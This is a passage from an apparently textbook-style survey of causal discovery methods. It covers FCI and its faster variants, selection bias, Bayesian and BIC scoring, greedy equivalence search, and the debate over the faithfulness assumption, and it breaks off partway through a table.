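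Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines described FCI in their 1993 book, and Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, extended it to biased samples. In its current form, it has five steps:

1. Start with a o–o edge between every pair, and remove edges as PC does.
2. Mark the v-structures provisionally.
3. Test the remaining edges again with additional conditioning sets, and delete any edge whose ends turn out to be independent.
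4. Change every mark back to a circle, and mark the v-structures again using the new skeleton and separating sets.
5. Apply further orientation rules until nothing changes.

The third step is necessary because PC searches for separating sets only among neighbours. That is enough when the table includes all the common causes, but not when some are hidden. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with five measured variables and two hidden ones. X1 and X5 are independent given X2, X3 and X4 together, but X3 is not a neighbour of X1 or X5, so PC never tests that set and leaves a false edge between them.

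FCI draws its additional conditioning sets from a larger group called Possible-D-SEP. The group for X contains every variable connected to X by a suitable path. Each variable between the ends of the path must be a collider on it, or the variables just before and after it must share an edge. If any set of measured variables separates X from Y, some subset of the Possible-D-SEP group for X or for Y also does.

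When FCI marks a v-structure, it puts arrowheads at the middle variable and leaves the circles at the far ends. Rules R1 to R3 then work much as they do in PC.

R4 has no counterpart in PC. It can determine whether V causes its neighbour Y or only shares a hidden cause with it, even when a link between V's neighbours rules out the usual test for a v-structure. It uses a path that starts at a variable W with no edge to Y and ends with V and then Y. Every variable between W and V must be a collider on the path and have an arrow to Y. V causes Y if V belongs to the separating set of W and Y; otherwise, they only share a hidden cause.

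These rules find every arrowhead that the independences determine, but Zhang (2007) showed in *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* that they miss some tails. He added six rules, R5 to R10, and proved that the full set is complete; a 2008 article gives a longer treatment. For instance, R8 turns X o→ Z into X → Z if the graph also contains X → Y → Z. If the tests are correct, each remaining circle is a tail in at least one graph that fits the independences and an arrowhead in at least one other, so no further rule could resolve it from the same independences.

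For the two treatments, FCI returns

treatment 1 o→ outcome 1 ↔ outcome 2 ←o treatment 2.

The clash is gone because FCI can put an arrowhead at each end of the same edge. It has correctly inferred that something hidden affects both outcomes, even though health is not among the four columns. The circles remain because the independences alone cannot rule out a hidden common cause of a treatment and its outcome. The experimenters can rule one out because they know they assigned the treatments at random.

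### The four-variable example

In the four-variable example from the previous section, the true graph is A → C ← B and C → D. FCI's first step removes the same three edges as PC. The search through Possible-D-SEP adds nothing, because the first step has already tried every set it proposes for the remaining edges. FCI then puts arrowheads at C on the edges from A and B, and R1 orients the edge between C and D. The output is

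A o→ C ←o B, and C → D.

PC draws arrows on all three edges, but only the arrow from C to D holds up without causal sufficiency.

The evidence for that arrow is that A and D are independent given C. If a hidden variable L affected both C and D, conditioning on C would open the path A → C ← L → D, and A and D would be dependent. Zhang calls an arrow like this "visible", meaning that the graph rules out a hidden common cause of the two variables it connects. So C causes D, and none of their correlation is due to confounding.

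This conclusion depends on a test finding no dependence, and the test can miss weak confounding. Suppose L has variance 1 and adds its full value to both C and D. The partial correlation of A and D given C is then −0.22, and with 1,000 rows the test statistic is about 7, far above the cutoff of 2.58. If L adds only half its value to each, the partial correlation is −0.08 and the test misses the dependence almost half the time. The resulting error would be small in this case, because a regression of D on C would estimate the effect as 1.08 instead of the true value of 1.

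No similar test exists for A and C. If A had no effect on C and a hidden variable caused both, A would still be independent of B, and independent of D given C. The arrowhead at C rules out C causing A, but the circle at A leaves open whether A causes C. More rows of data would not settle this, but adding two columns might, if they recorded unrelated causes of A that affect C only through A. Those causes would form a v-structure at A, and R1 would give A → C by the same argument as for C → D.

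### Selection bias

Hidden variables can also bias the data by determining which cases enter the table. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) gives the example of satellite observations, which are more likely when the cloud cover is thin. Collecting more rows in the same way does not remove the bias.

Selection bias can affect even a randomised trial. In an example by Christopher Meek that Zhang quotes, a useless drug has unpleasant side effects, which are worse for sicker patients. Many of the sicker patients on the drug drop out. Those who stay in the treatment group are healthier than the control group and recover faster, so the drug is correlated with recovery among the patients who remain in the trial.

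Spirtes, Meek and Richardson showed that we can still use FCI on such samples if we read its output more cautiously. A tail at X now means that X causes Y or affects who is in the sample. The MAG for the drug trial has an arrow from the drug to recovery only because the drug affects who drops out. A double-headed arrow still means that neither variable causes the other, but it no longer proves that they share a hidden cause.

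The arrow from C to D in the four-variable example still means that C causes D. The tail at C could otherwise mean that C affects selection, but the arrowheads at C rule that out.

Independences can sometimes reveal selection bias. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four variables and only two independences: X1 and X4 are independent given X2 and X3, and X2 and X3 are independent given X1 and X4. Together these imply that all four variables affected who entered the sample. FCI represents this with plain lines, which rules R5 to R7 handle. Analysts who assume there is no selection bias can leave out those three rules.

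### The cost, and a faster version

The additional search makes FCI slow. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables even if each variable has only a few neighbours, whereas PC's running time does not. A Possible-D-SEP group of 25 variables has about 34 million subsets. In 1995, Spirtes, Meek and Richardson reported that FCI could often handle up to 100 variables in simulations if the true graph had few edges.

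Colombo and colleagues devised RFCI (really fast causal inference), which skips the Possible-D-SEP search and instead runs a few extra tests before it marks a v-structure or applies R4. These tests use smaller conditioning sets, which also makes them more reliable when the table has few rows. In simulations with about 450 measured variables and 1,000 rows, RFCI took about 40 seconds on average, compared with about 10,000 seconds for the fastest versions of FCI, and made a similar number of errors.

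RFCI can leave in an edge that FCI would delete, but its arrowheads and tails are still correct if the independence tests are correct. When Colombo and colleagues gave both algorithms perfect independence information on 3,000 random graphs with up to 25 variables, the outputs differed on only six graphs, by one edge each. A later algorithm, FCI+, avoids this loss. According to *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017), it is complete and its running time grows only polynomially when the graph is sparse.

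Dropping the assumption of causal sufficiency loses information, and none of these algorithms recovers it. Colombo and colleagues suggest running RFCI alongside PC to see how much hidden variables could matter.

### Learning about the hidden variables themselves

FCI can show that two measured variables share a hidden cause, but it is not designed to find how hidden variables affect one another. In a personality survey, those effects may be what researchers most want to know, because the answers matter mostly as measurements of traits that nobody can observe directly.

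Suppose that one hidden trait L affects the answers to four questions, each equal to a multiple of L plus independent noise. No two answers are independent, whatever one conditions on, so FCI returns a o–o edge between every pair. But the covariances satisfy

cov(X1, X3) × cov(X2, X4) = cov(X1, X4) × cov(X2, X3),

because both sides equal the product of the four multipliers and the square of L's variance. In matrix terms, the 2 × 2 block of covariances between {X1, X2} and {X3, X4} has rank 1 instead of 2. If the four answers affected each other directly in arbitrary ways, this would hold only by coincidence. Rank-based methods use such patterns to find hidden variables, at the price of assuming linear relations.

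Dai and colleagues proved that ranks remain informative under selection bias if selection depends on weighted sums of the variables. But ranks cannot always distinguish selection bias from hidden common causes. If one weighted sum of four independent variables determines who enters a sample, the variables' covariances in that sample satisfy the same equation as those of the four survey answers. Some larger structures have rank patterns that only selection can produce.

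For surveys in which each question measures a single trait, Dai and colleagues use ranks to find the independences among the traits, then run FCI on the traits. In simulations with 5 to 20 hidden variables, their method produced fewer wrong marks than FCI, PC or a recent score-based method applied to the answers. The setup favoured the new method, which was given all the questions and the trait each one measured, while the others were given one randomly chosen question per trait.

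They also applied the method to the World Values Survey in Canada, China and Germany. In all three countries the output suggested that social trust influenced who completed the questionnaire. This is plausible, but they did not check it against data on people who declined to answer.

Zheng and colleagues used a rank-based method to analyze nearly 20,000 people's answers to a 50-question Big Five personality questionnaire. In the resulting graph, most questions about the same trait were near a common hidden variable, and there were arrows between hidden variables. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating these variables as confirmed traits, because a variable might mix several groups of questions or reflect a habit of answering in a certain way. Their analysis also did not allow for selection bias. Dai and colleagues applied their own method to the same questionnaire and found signs that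 agreeableness had influenced who took part, so some of the arrows between hidden variables may reflect who chose to answer.

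## Score-based search: from Bayesian scores to GES

PC and FCI build a graph from many separate decisions about whether variables are independent, and one wrong decision can cause errors elsewhere in the graph. Score-based methods instead score each candidate graph by how well it explains the whole dataset, then search for the graph with the highest score.

### The probability of a graph

Around 1990, building a diagnostic program usually meant asking experts which variables depended on which, and this took a lot of time. Cooper and Herskovits (1992), in *A Bayesian Method for the Induction of Probabilistic Networks from Data*, showed how to learn a graph of these dependencies from a database of past cases instead. They also proposed letting a user enter a hypothetical graph and having the program calculate how probable it is given the data.

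Their example has ten cases and three yes-or-no variables: a fault x1 and two findings, x2 and x3. They compare the chain x1 → x2 → x3, in which the fault affects x3 only through x2, with the fork x2 ← x1 → x3, in which it affects x3 directly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a graph G given the data D is proportional to

P(G) × P(D | G).

P(G) is the probability of the graph before anyone sees the data. P(D | G) is the probability of getting this table if G is right, averaged over all the values that the unknown probabilities in G could take. Cooper and Herskovits treat those values as equally likely, and the average then has an exact formula. For each variable, sort the rows into groups that share the same values of its direct causes. If the variable is yes-or-no, each group contributes the factor

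(number of yes)! × (number of no)! / (number of rows + 1)!

and P(D | G) is the product of all the factors.

The chain groups the rows for x3 by x2. All five cases with x2 have x3, which gives 5! × 0!/6! = 1/6. One of the five cases without x2 has x3, which gives 1! × 4!/6! = 1/30. The fork groups the same rows by x1, where the counts are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, so the factors are 1/30 and 1/60. The factors for x1 and x2 are the same in both graphs. If the two graphs were equally probable beforehand, the chain is now ten times as probable as the fork. Cooper and Herskovits generated the table from the chain, so the comparison favors the correct graph with ten rows of data.

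The average also guards against unnecessary arrows. If we add an arrow from x1 to x3, the graph can fit any table at least as well as the chain can, but the rows for x3 now fall into four small groups. The factors for these groups multiply to 1/400 instead of 1/180, so the larger graph is less than half as probable as the chain.

This score is decomposable, meaning that it splits into one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. A program that adds or removes one arrow therefore has to recalculate only one term.

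### Equivalent graphs should score alike

The same formula gives the chain a probability of 2.23 × 10⁻⁹ and the reversed chain x3 → x2 → x1 a probability of 2.29 × 10⁻⁹. The two graphs are Markov equivalent, so the 3 percent difference can't be evidence about direction. It comes from the assumption that all values of each conditional probability are equally likely, which works like adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" to every group. A variable with a direct cause has more groups than one without, so reversing the arrows changes the imaginary data.

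Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (1995), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, removed this flaw. In their BDe score, the analyst chooses a total number of imaginary cases and spreads them over all combinations of values, in the same way for every graph. A group with N real and N′ imaginary cases then contributes

Γ(N′)/Γ(N′ + N) × ∏ Γ(N′ₖ + Nₖ)/Γ(N′ₖ),

where k runs over the values of the variable and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Heckerman and colleagues proved that equivalent DAGs always get the same value of P(D | G). If they are also equally probable beforehand, they get the same overall score, a property called score equivalence.

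An analyst who has a guess at the network can distribute the imaginary cases according to that guess, using more cases if they are more confident in it. Heckerman and colleagues tried this with a faulty guess at the ALARM network and 10,000 rows generated from the real one. The resulting graph was much closer to the real network than the guess was. Distributing the cases evenly gives a variant called BDeu, which is still in use. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) pairs it with the search method described below.

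Heckerman and colleagues acknowledge that X → Y and Y → X are different causal hypotheses. But they assume that data can't help choose between equivalent graphs, which they found reasonable in many real problems. Under that assumption, any preference for one direction must come from the prior, P(G). So when a program outputs a single high-scoring DAG, some of its arrows may reflect prior opinion or an arbitrary choice between ties.

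### BIC

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, dates from 1978 and needs no imaginary cases:

BIC = ln P(D | G, best-fitting parameters) − (d/2) ln n,

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of rows. Chickering and Meek (2002), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, explain that it approximates the logarithm of the Bayesian score, with an error that stays bounded as the table grows. Both scores are consistent. In a large enough sample, they are highest for the graph with the fewest parameters that can represent the distribution exactly.

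For linear relations with Gaussian noise, BIC has a simple form. Adding an arrow from X to Y multiplies the unexplained variance of Y by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the partial correlation of X and Y given the other direct causes of Y. The arrow therefore

gains −(n/2) ln(1 − ρ²) and costs ½ ln n.

Partial correlation is symmetric, so for two variables X → Y and Y → X score the same.

PC's user has to choose a significance level, but BIC implies one. For a single edge, weighing the improvement in fit against BIC's penalty is roughly a test at the 0.04 level with 60 rows, 0.009 with 1,000 and 0.0002 with a million. As the sample grows, the level falls fast enough to exclude false edges but slowly enough that weak true edges can still be included.

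### Too many graphs to try

The number of DAGs rises from 25 for three variables to 543 for four, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 130 years to score every DAG on ten variables. Scoring each equivalence class once would help little. Chickering (2002), in *Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures*, cites counts suggesting that, with ten or more variables, a class contains only about 3.7 DAGs on average.

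A better method might avoid trying them all, but the search problem is itself hard. Chickering (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, showed that finding a DAG with a BDe score above a given level is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. That proof used a contrived prior and a table with a single row, so more data might still have made the problem easier. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, ruled this out for any consistent score. They showed that finding the simplest DAG that can represent the distribution is NP-hard even with unlimited data. It is still NP-hard if a perfect oracle answers every question about independence, and if each variable may have at most three direct causes.

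This result doesn't contradict PC's guarantee, because the proof uses distributions that involve hidden variables, and no DAG over the measured variables is faithful to those distributions. Chickering and colleagues note that the problem can be solved efficiently if the distribution is faithful to a DAG and the analyst knows a limit on the number of direct causes, or if the analyst knows an order of the variables that fits the best graph. They add that neither case is likely in most real problems.

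### Greedy equivalence search

A greedy search makes whichever small change raises the score most, and stops when no change raises it. It can therefore stop at a graph that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best. Searching over individual DAGs adds another problem, because the program has to pick one member of each equivalence class, and that arbitrary choice determines which graphs it can reach next.

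Greedy equivalence search (GES) moves between equivalence classes instead, and represents each one by its CPDAG. Christopher Meek proposed it in his 1997 thesis, and Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, worked out an efficient version and proved that it works. It has two phases:

1. Start with no edges. Consider every way of adding one arrow to any DAG in the current class, make the addition that raises the score most, and move to the class of the resulting DAG. Repeat until no addition raises the score.
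2. Consider every way of deleting one edge from any DAG in the current class, make the deletion that raises the score most, and repeat until no deletion raises the score.

In the four-variable example from the section on PC, with 1,000 rows, each edge costs ½ ln 1,000 = 3.45. Using the exact correlations, the first phase goes as follows:

| Current class | Best addition | Gain | Next best kind of addition |
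|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | C — D | 693 | A — C or B — C: 203 |
| C — D | A — C (B — C ties with it) | 203 | A — D or B — D: 144 |
| A — C — D | B → C, with A → C | 347 | B — C, with no v-structure: 203 |
| A → C ← B, C → D | None | | A — B, A — D or B — D: 0 |

The third step shows why it helps to search whole classes. The class A — C — D contains three DAGs. In the DAG with A → C, adding B → C raises the score by 347, because B and C have a partial correlation of 0.707 given A. In the DAG with C → A and C → D, the same addition raises it by only 203. A program whose current DAG was the second of these would miss the better move, even though the data gave no reason to prefer that DAG to the others in the class.

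The second phase deletes nothing, because removing any of the three edges would worsen the score by at least 347. The output is A → C ← B and C → D, the same as PC's.

Suppose instead that the first phase reached A → D ← B, D → C, with D wrongly placed as the common effect, which is a real risk when D follows C closely. That graph implies that A and C are independent given D, but their partial correlation is 1/3, so GES adds A → C for a gain of 59 and then B → C for a gain of 144. The graph now has five edges, and its equivalence class includes a DAG in which C → D. Since D is independent of A and B given C, the second phase deletes A → D and B → D, for a gain of 3.45 each, and arrives at the correct graph.

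### Why the search does not get stuck

Chickering and Meek's proof relies on local consistency, a property of BIC and the Bayesian scores in large samples. This property means that adding an arrow from X to Y raises the score if X and Y are dependent given Y's existing direct causes, and lowers it if they are independent given those causes.

The first phase stops only at a graph that can represent the distribution, though that graph may have too many edges. If a graph can't represent the distribution, some variable in it depends on its non-effects even given its direct causes. If the variable depends on them as a group, it depends on at least one of them individually, and adding an arrow from that one would raise the score, so the first phase would continue.

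The second phase needs a different argument, which depended on a conjecture of Meek's that Chickering proved. Let G and H be DAGs, where H can represent every distribution that G can. Meek conjectured that G can be turned into H by adding or reversing one arrow at a time, so that each reversal keeps the graph in the same equivalence class and H can represent every distribution that each intermediate graph can.

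Let G be the true graph and H a graph with unnecessary edges. Undoing the last addition in the sequence removes one edge from a DAG in H's class, and the smaller graph can still represent the distribution. It has fewer parameters, so its score is higher. The second phase therefore continues past H until it reaches the class of G. Chickering and Meek call this result somewhat surprising, because the search can move from each class to relatively few others. The number of possible moves from a class can still be exponential when its graphs are dense, although they report that on real data the search reached only simple classes.

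Like PC, GES assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency. It needs a consistent score, where PC needs correct independence tests. BIC for linear Gaussian data is consistent only if the data are in fact linear and Gaussian. If D were C² plus noise, GES would miss the edge between C and D, as PC does with Fisher's test. Both methods also fail if Y records whether two fair coins match. Y is independent of each coin separately, so PC deletes every edge and GES never adds one.

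Chickering and Meek could prove only that, when some variables are hidden, GES finds a DAG that represents the distribution and has no needless edges. The arrows in such a DAG need not be causal. One of their simulations has the same structure as the example of two randomised treatments in the section on FCI, where a hidden variable affects both outcomes. Two classes of DAG meet the requirement, and both contain a false arrow between the two outcomes and another false arrow from one treatment to the other treatment's outcome. GES found one of these classes more and more often as the sample grew from 10 to 655,360 rows. On the same data, PC's arrows would clash, which would alert the analyst to a problem, but GES gives no such warning because it always returns a consistent graph.

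### When PC and GES disagree

PC and GES make some of the same errors in finite samples. In the four-variable example, the chance correlation between A and B that makes PC lose all its arrows also causes errors in GES, in nearly the same samples. This is because the two methods keep an edge at almost the same correlation. In GES, the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for an added edge at a correlation of 0.083, and the cutoff in PC's test is about 0.082.

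With 60 rows, however, PC and GES often differ. PC loses the true edge between A and C about half the time, because its test of A and C given D is weak. GES compares how much an edge improves the fit with the penalty for adding it, conditioning only on the direct causes in the current graph. Adding this edge improves the fit by about 12, against a penalty of 2.05, so GES will normally keep it.

A wrong test can also contradict a correct one. In an example from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, education and race are independent, and both affect occupation. The tests correctly find education and race independent overall, but wrongly find them independent given occupation. No DAG that fits the other tests could satisfy both results. A version of PC accepts both and leaves some edges undirected. GES never has to combine the two results, because it compares only whole DAGs.

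GES more often makes the opposite mistake of adding too many edges. In *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025) generated 100 tables of 1,000 rows from one four-variable graph and compared the scores for adding a correct edge and a false one. The false edge scored higher in 31 tables. The second phase removes such edges in theory, but it may not in a finite sample. *CauTion* (2026) describes GES as prone to local optima and sensitive to the choice of score, although the proof shows that neither matters with unlimited data.

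### Faster searches and searches over orders

Much of the later work has made GES faster. *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* (Chickering and Meek, 2015) restricts the moves GES considers, so that the number of score evaluations grows only polynomially with the number of variables when the true graph has limited complexity. This restricted version keeps the large-sample guarantee of GES. In 2017, Joseph Ramsey and colleagues ran a parallel version called fast GES on simulated data with a million variables and a sparse true graph.

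Other methods search over orders of the variables. If no effect comes before its cause in the order, finding the graph is fairly easy, because each variable's direct causes are among the variables before it. A wrong order leads to extra edges. In the four-variable example, the order A, B, C, D gives the three true edges, while D, A, B, C needs all six possible edges to represent the same distribution. Only two of the 24 orders give three edges, and both lead to the true graph. Ten variables have 3.6 million orders, which is far fewer than the number of DAGs.

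GRaSP (2022) searches for the order of variables that gives the sparsest graph. *CauTion* notes that GRaSP handles more variables than earlier methods of this kind but is still slow when the true graph is dense. BOSS (2023) repeatedly moves one variable to the place in the order that gives the highest score. Both are now standard baselines alongside fast GES, for example in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*.

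### Combining tests with scores

Hybrid methods use tests for some decisions and scores for others. Tsamardinos, Brown and Aliferis (2006) introduced Max-Min Hill-Climbing, which finds the skeleton with tests and then directs the edges with a greedy search on a Bayesian score. They report that it outperformed PC and GES on average in an extensive comparison. But Ejaz and Bareinboim point out that it has no large-sample guarantee, so more data won't necessarily lead it to the right graph.

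Ejaz and Bareinboim's method, LGES, brings something like PC's deletion rule into the first phase of GES. GES can usually add an edge between two variables in several ways, depending on which member of the equivalence class receives it. If any of these lowers the score, the two variables are probably independent given some set, and one such set is enough to show that they have no link. GES could still add the edge in another way that raises the score, but LGES skips the pair at that step.

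The tests used 50 random graphs of each size, with up to 150 variables and about twice as many edges, and 10,000 rows of linear Gaussian data. LGES was up to ten times faster than GES and made up to half as many errors. With 150 variables, it got around 30 edges wrong on average. Almost all the errors were extra edges or wrong directions, so with this many rows the stricter rule rarely lost a true edge. PC was fast but less accurate than GES. The most accurate version of LGES checks every way of adding an edge, and nobody has proved that it always finds the right class with unlimited data. A version that checks only one DAG in the class has that guarantee and also beat GES.

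LGES can also use an expert's guesses about which edges exist. Starting GES from a graph that contains the guesses risks keeping the false ones. LGES uses the guesses only to decide which edges to try first, and adds an edge only if it raises the score. Ejaz and Bareinboim tested this with 1,000 rows of data, 50 variables and about half as many guesses as true edges. Even when half or more of the guesses were wrong, the stricter version of LGES was more accurate than GES without any guesses.

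These simulations satisfied every assumption that GES makes, including linearity and Gaussian noise, so they don't show which method is best on other data. In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared older and newer methods on 1,200 simulated systems and on real tables with published graphs. Some of the simulated systems were random, and others were based on real-world processes or scientific equations. The rankings changed substantially from one family of datasets to another, and no method was best in all of them.

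*Statistically Efficient Greedy Equivalence Search* (Chickering, 2020) addresses another small-sample weakness of GES. When a variable has many direct causes in the current graph, each new score depends on small groups of rows. Chickering proved that if no variable has more than k direct causes in the true graph, a greedy search can recover that graph in the limit using scores that condition on at most k variables. In small simulations, this search's advantage over GES grew with the complexity of the true graph.

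### Interventions and hidden variables

Greedy interventional equivalence search, or GIES (2012), extends GES to datasets that include experimental data. An intervention on X removes the arrows into X, so two DAGs that observational data can't distinguish may imply different experimental results. This usually makes the equivalence classes smaller. Ejaz and Bareinboim report that GIES does not always reach the right class, even with unlimited data.

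Their alternative first runs LGES on the observational rows, then uses the experiments to direct the remaining plain lines. For a line between X and Y, it takes the rows in which experimenters set X but not Y, and checks whether X still helps to predict Y. If it does, the arrow runs from X to Y; otherwise, it runs from Y to X. Meek's rules then direct any other lines whose direction follows from these. Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that this gives the right class in the limit if the observational search did. In simulations with one intervention for every ten variables and 1,000 rows per intervention, it was up to ten times faster than GIES, and its stricter version was about as accurate. The experiments can't correct a wrong skeleton because they are used only after the observational search has finished.

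*Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Linear Causal Models* (2025) extends greedy search to graphs with hidden variables. The method looks for a graph with the fewest free parameters among those that reproduce the covariances of the measured variables as well as the true graph would. With unlimited data, it provably finds the correct equivalence class, but only for linear models in which the hidden variables have a particular arrangement of measured effects. FCI needs neither linearity nor this arrangement, but its output gives less information about how the hidden variables affect one another.

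## The dispute over faithfulness

PC, FCI and GES all assume faithfulness, which means that the only independences among the variables are those the graph implies. Critics' main objections are that effects in real systems often cancel, which creates other independences, and that effects may nearly cancel, which no fixed number of rows is enough to rule out.

### When two effects cancel

Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, give the example of a room with a thermostat. Opening a window lets in cold air, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the two effects on the room's temperature cancel. In numbers, let A be how far the window is open, B the heating and C the temperature (these are not the variables of the four-variable example), with

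B = A + noise, and C = B − A + noise.

A and the two noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The true graph has the arrows A → B, B → C and A → C. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels A, so C is the sum of the two noise terms and is independent of A.

PC therefore deletes the edge between A and C and stores the empty set. It keeps the other two edges, because A and B remain dependent given C, as do B and C given A. Since B is not in the separating set, PC makes it a collider and returns

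A → B ← C.

This graph misses the arrow from A to C and reverses the one from B to C. Every test gave the correct result, so more data will not help. GES returns the same graph, because that graph represents the distribution exactly with two edges and so scores higher than the true graph, which has three.

The reversed arrow is the more serious mistake. PC's graph correctly implies that opening the window leaves the temperature unchanged on average while the thermostat is working. But it also implies that turning up the heating by hand would not warm the room, which is false.

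A hidden common cause can make even the missing edge misleading. In an example from Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes, Y is a later measure of disease, and Z is an unmeasured common cause:

X = aZ + noise, and Y = bX + cZ + noise.

All three variables have variance 1, so the covariance of X and Y is b + ac, which is zero if a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8. Smoking then has a large effect on the disease, but whatever leads people to smoke also protects them from the disease. An analyst who assumes faithfulness will conclude that smoking does not cause the disease.

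### Cartwright's objection and the probability-zero reply

Cartwright argued from the late 1980s that cancelling effects are common in designed and evolved systems. A thermostat is designed to cancel effects, and the human body regulates its own temperature in a similar way. Glymour (1999) wrote that he had left a decade of her criticism unanswered, apart from a short comment on one of her examples.

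The usual defence is the argument, mentioned in the section on PC, that exact cancellation has probability zero. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this for linear Gaussian models in their 1993 book, and Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, extended it to variables with finitely many values. Any independence that the graph does not imply holds only where some polynomial in the model's parameters equals zero. In the window example, if a is the effect of A on B, b that of B on C, and c that of A on C, the polynomial is c + ab. The values that make it zero form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. A graph has only finitely many such surfaces, so parameters drawn from any smooth distribution have zero probability of landing on one.

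This establishes that if the parameters vary smoothly and nothing ties them together, faithfulness fails only in special cases. It doesn't answer Cartwright's objection, because a thermostat's designer does tie them together by choosing a and b so that ab offsets c. The disagreement is then about how many real systems work like this, which a theorem can't settle.

Defenders can add that ordinary statistical practice already relies on the assumption. Robins and colleagues point out that researchers often drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is small, and so treat conditional independence as evidence of no effect. But they also cite a count that makes faithfulness look less natural. Four variables can have 18,300 patterns of conditional independence, and DAGs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

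### Freedman and Humphreys

The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman attacked the whole programme in a 1996 review of *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines replied in 1997 that their algorithms had been proved correct under clearly stated assumptions, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. In *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?* (1999), Freedman and Humphreys called claims to have a rigorous engine for inferring causation from association "premature at best" and said the published examples pointed to failure rather than success. They also objected that the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size.

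The 1997 reply does not answer this last objection, because the proofs concern what happens as the sample grows without limit. Meek had already conceded that with real data, the interesting problems come from near violations of faithfulness.

### Near misses

Suppose that the heating offsets most of the cold air but not all of it:

C = B − 0.9A + noise.

This model is faithful, and the correlation of A and C is about 0.07. With 500 rows, the expected test statistic is 1.6, well below PC's cutoff of 2.58, so PC will usually miss the dependence and return the same wrong graph as before. With 5,000 rows, the expected statistic is 5.0, and PC normally keeps all three edges and leaves them undirected, which is the correct CPDAG. GES also tends to miss the edge between A and C with 500 rows, because adding it improves the fit by only about 1.2, against a penalty of 3.1. With 5,000 rows, the improvement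 is about 12, against a penalty of 4.3.

The catch is that 5,000 rows are enough only for this particular model. If the cancellation is closer, the analyst needs more:

| Direct effect of A on C | Correlation of A and C | Rows for an expected statistic of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.07 | 5,000 |
| −0.99 | 0.007 | 500,000 |
| −0.999 | 0.0007 | 50 million |

The effect of B on C is 1 in every row of the table, but PC reverses the arrow between them whenever the sample is too small. So PC can get the direction wrong even when an effect is large enough to matter.

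### Pointwise and uniform consistency

Robins and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem. Two of them, Scheines and Spirtes, had helped to devise the methods under attack. They consider tests that may answer "no effect", "effect" or "no decision". A test is pointwise consistent if, for each faithful distribution, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if the worst-case probability of a wrong answer, over all faithful distributions at once, also goes to zero. (When the true effect is not zero, the worst case covers only effects above some minimum size, which can be as small as one likes.)

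An analyst using a uniformly consistent test can calculate in advance how many rows will keep the error rate below, say, 5 percent. If the test is only pointwise consistent, the number needed depends on the unknown distribution, so the analyst never knows whether the sample is large enough.

The main results concern the effect of one yes-or-no variable on another. They assume the Markov condition and that any common cause has finitely many values.

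| Situation | Pointwise consistent test | Uniformly consistent test |
|---|---|---|
| Time order known, all common causes measured | Exists | Exists |
| Time order known, possible hidden common cause | Exists under faithfulness | Does not exist |
| Time order unknown, no hidden common causes | Exists under faithfulness | Does not exist |
| Randomised experiment | Exists | Exists |

The second line is about testing whether the effect is zero. The third is about testing whether it equals a given nonzero value, and its graph has the same shape as the four-variable example in the section on PC. The tests do not include any that always return "no decision", since those would trivially avoid mistakes.

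For every sample size, the proof constructs a faithful distribution in which X has a large effect on Y, yet the data look almost exactly like data from a distribution with no effect. The result therefore applies to any method, including BIC and Bayesian scores. Robins and colleagues show that in linear Gaussian models with possible hidden variables, no set of additional measured variables makes a uniformly consistent test possible. This result also applies to the arrow from C to D that FCI could establish in the four-variable example.

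Bayesian analysts can partly avoid this problem. If the prior is smooth and does not change with the sample, misleading near violations of faithfulness become rarer as the sample grows, and the analyst's beliefs converge on the truth. But if the prior probability that there is no hidden confounding is small enough relative to the sample size, the analyst never learns from the data whether X causes Y.

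The theorem supports Freedman and Humphreys on sample size by showing that, without stronger assumptions, no finite sample guarantees even an approximately correct answer. The problem is not unique to causal discovery. Robins and colleagues note that stepwise regression has it too. Studies that measure every confounder also have it if the confounders are continuous and nobody assumes that their effects are smooth.

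### How common near violations are

An obvious remedy is to assume that near-violations of faithfulness do not occur. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, proposed λ-strong faithfulness for Gaussian data. It requires that whenever a set S does not d-separate X from Y, their partial correlation given S is larger than λ in absolute value. This assumption makes uniformly consistent inference possible, however small λ is.

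The probability-zero defence no longer works for this stronger assumption. Each surface of exact cancellation becomes a slab with some thickness, and slabs have volume. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how much of the parameter space these slabs fill. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with effects drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1. These are the results for ten variables with an average of two neighbours each, next to the number of rows at which PC's test at the 0.01 level would detect a correlation of size λ half the time:

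| λ | Share of models that violate λ-strong faithfulness | Rows needed |
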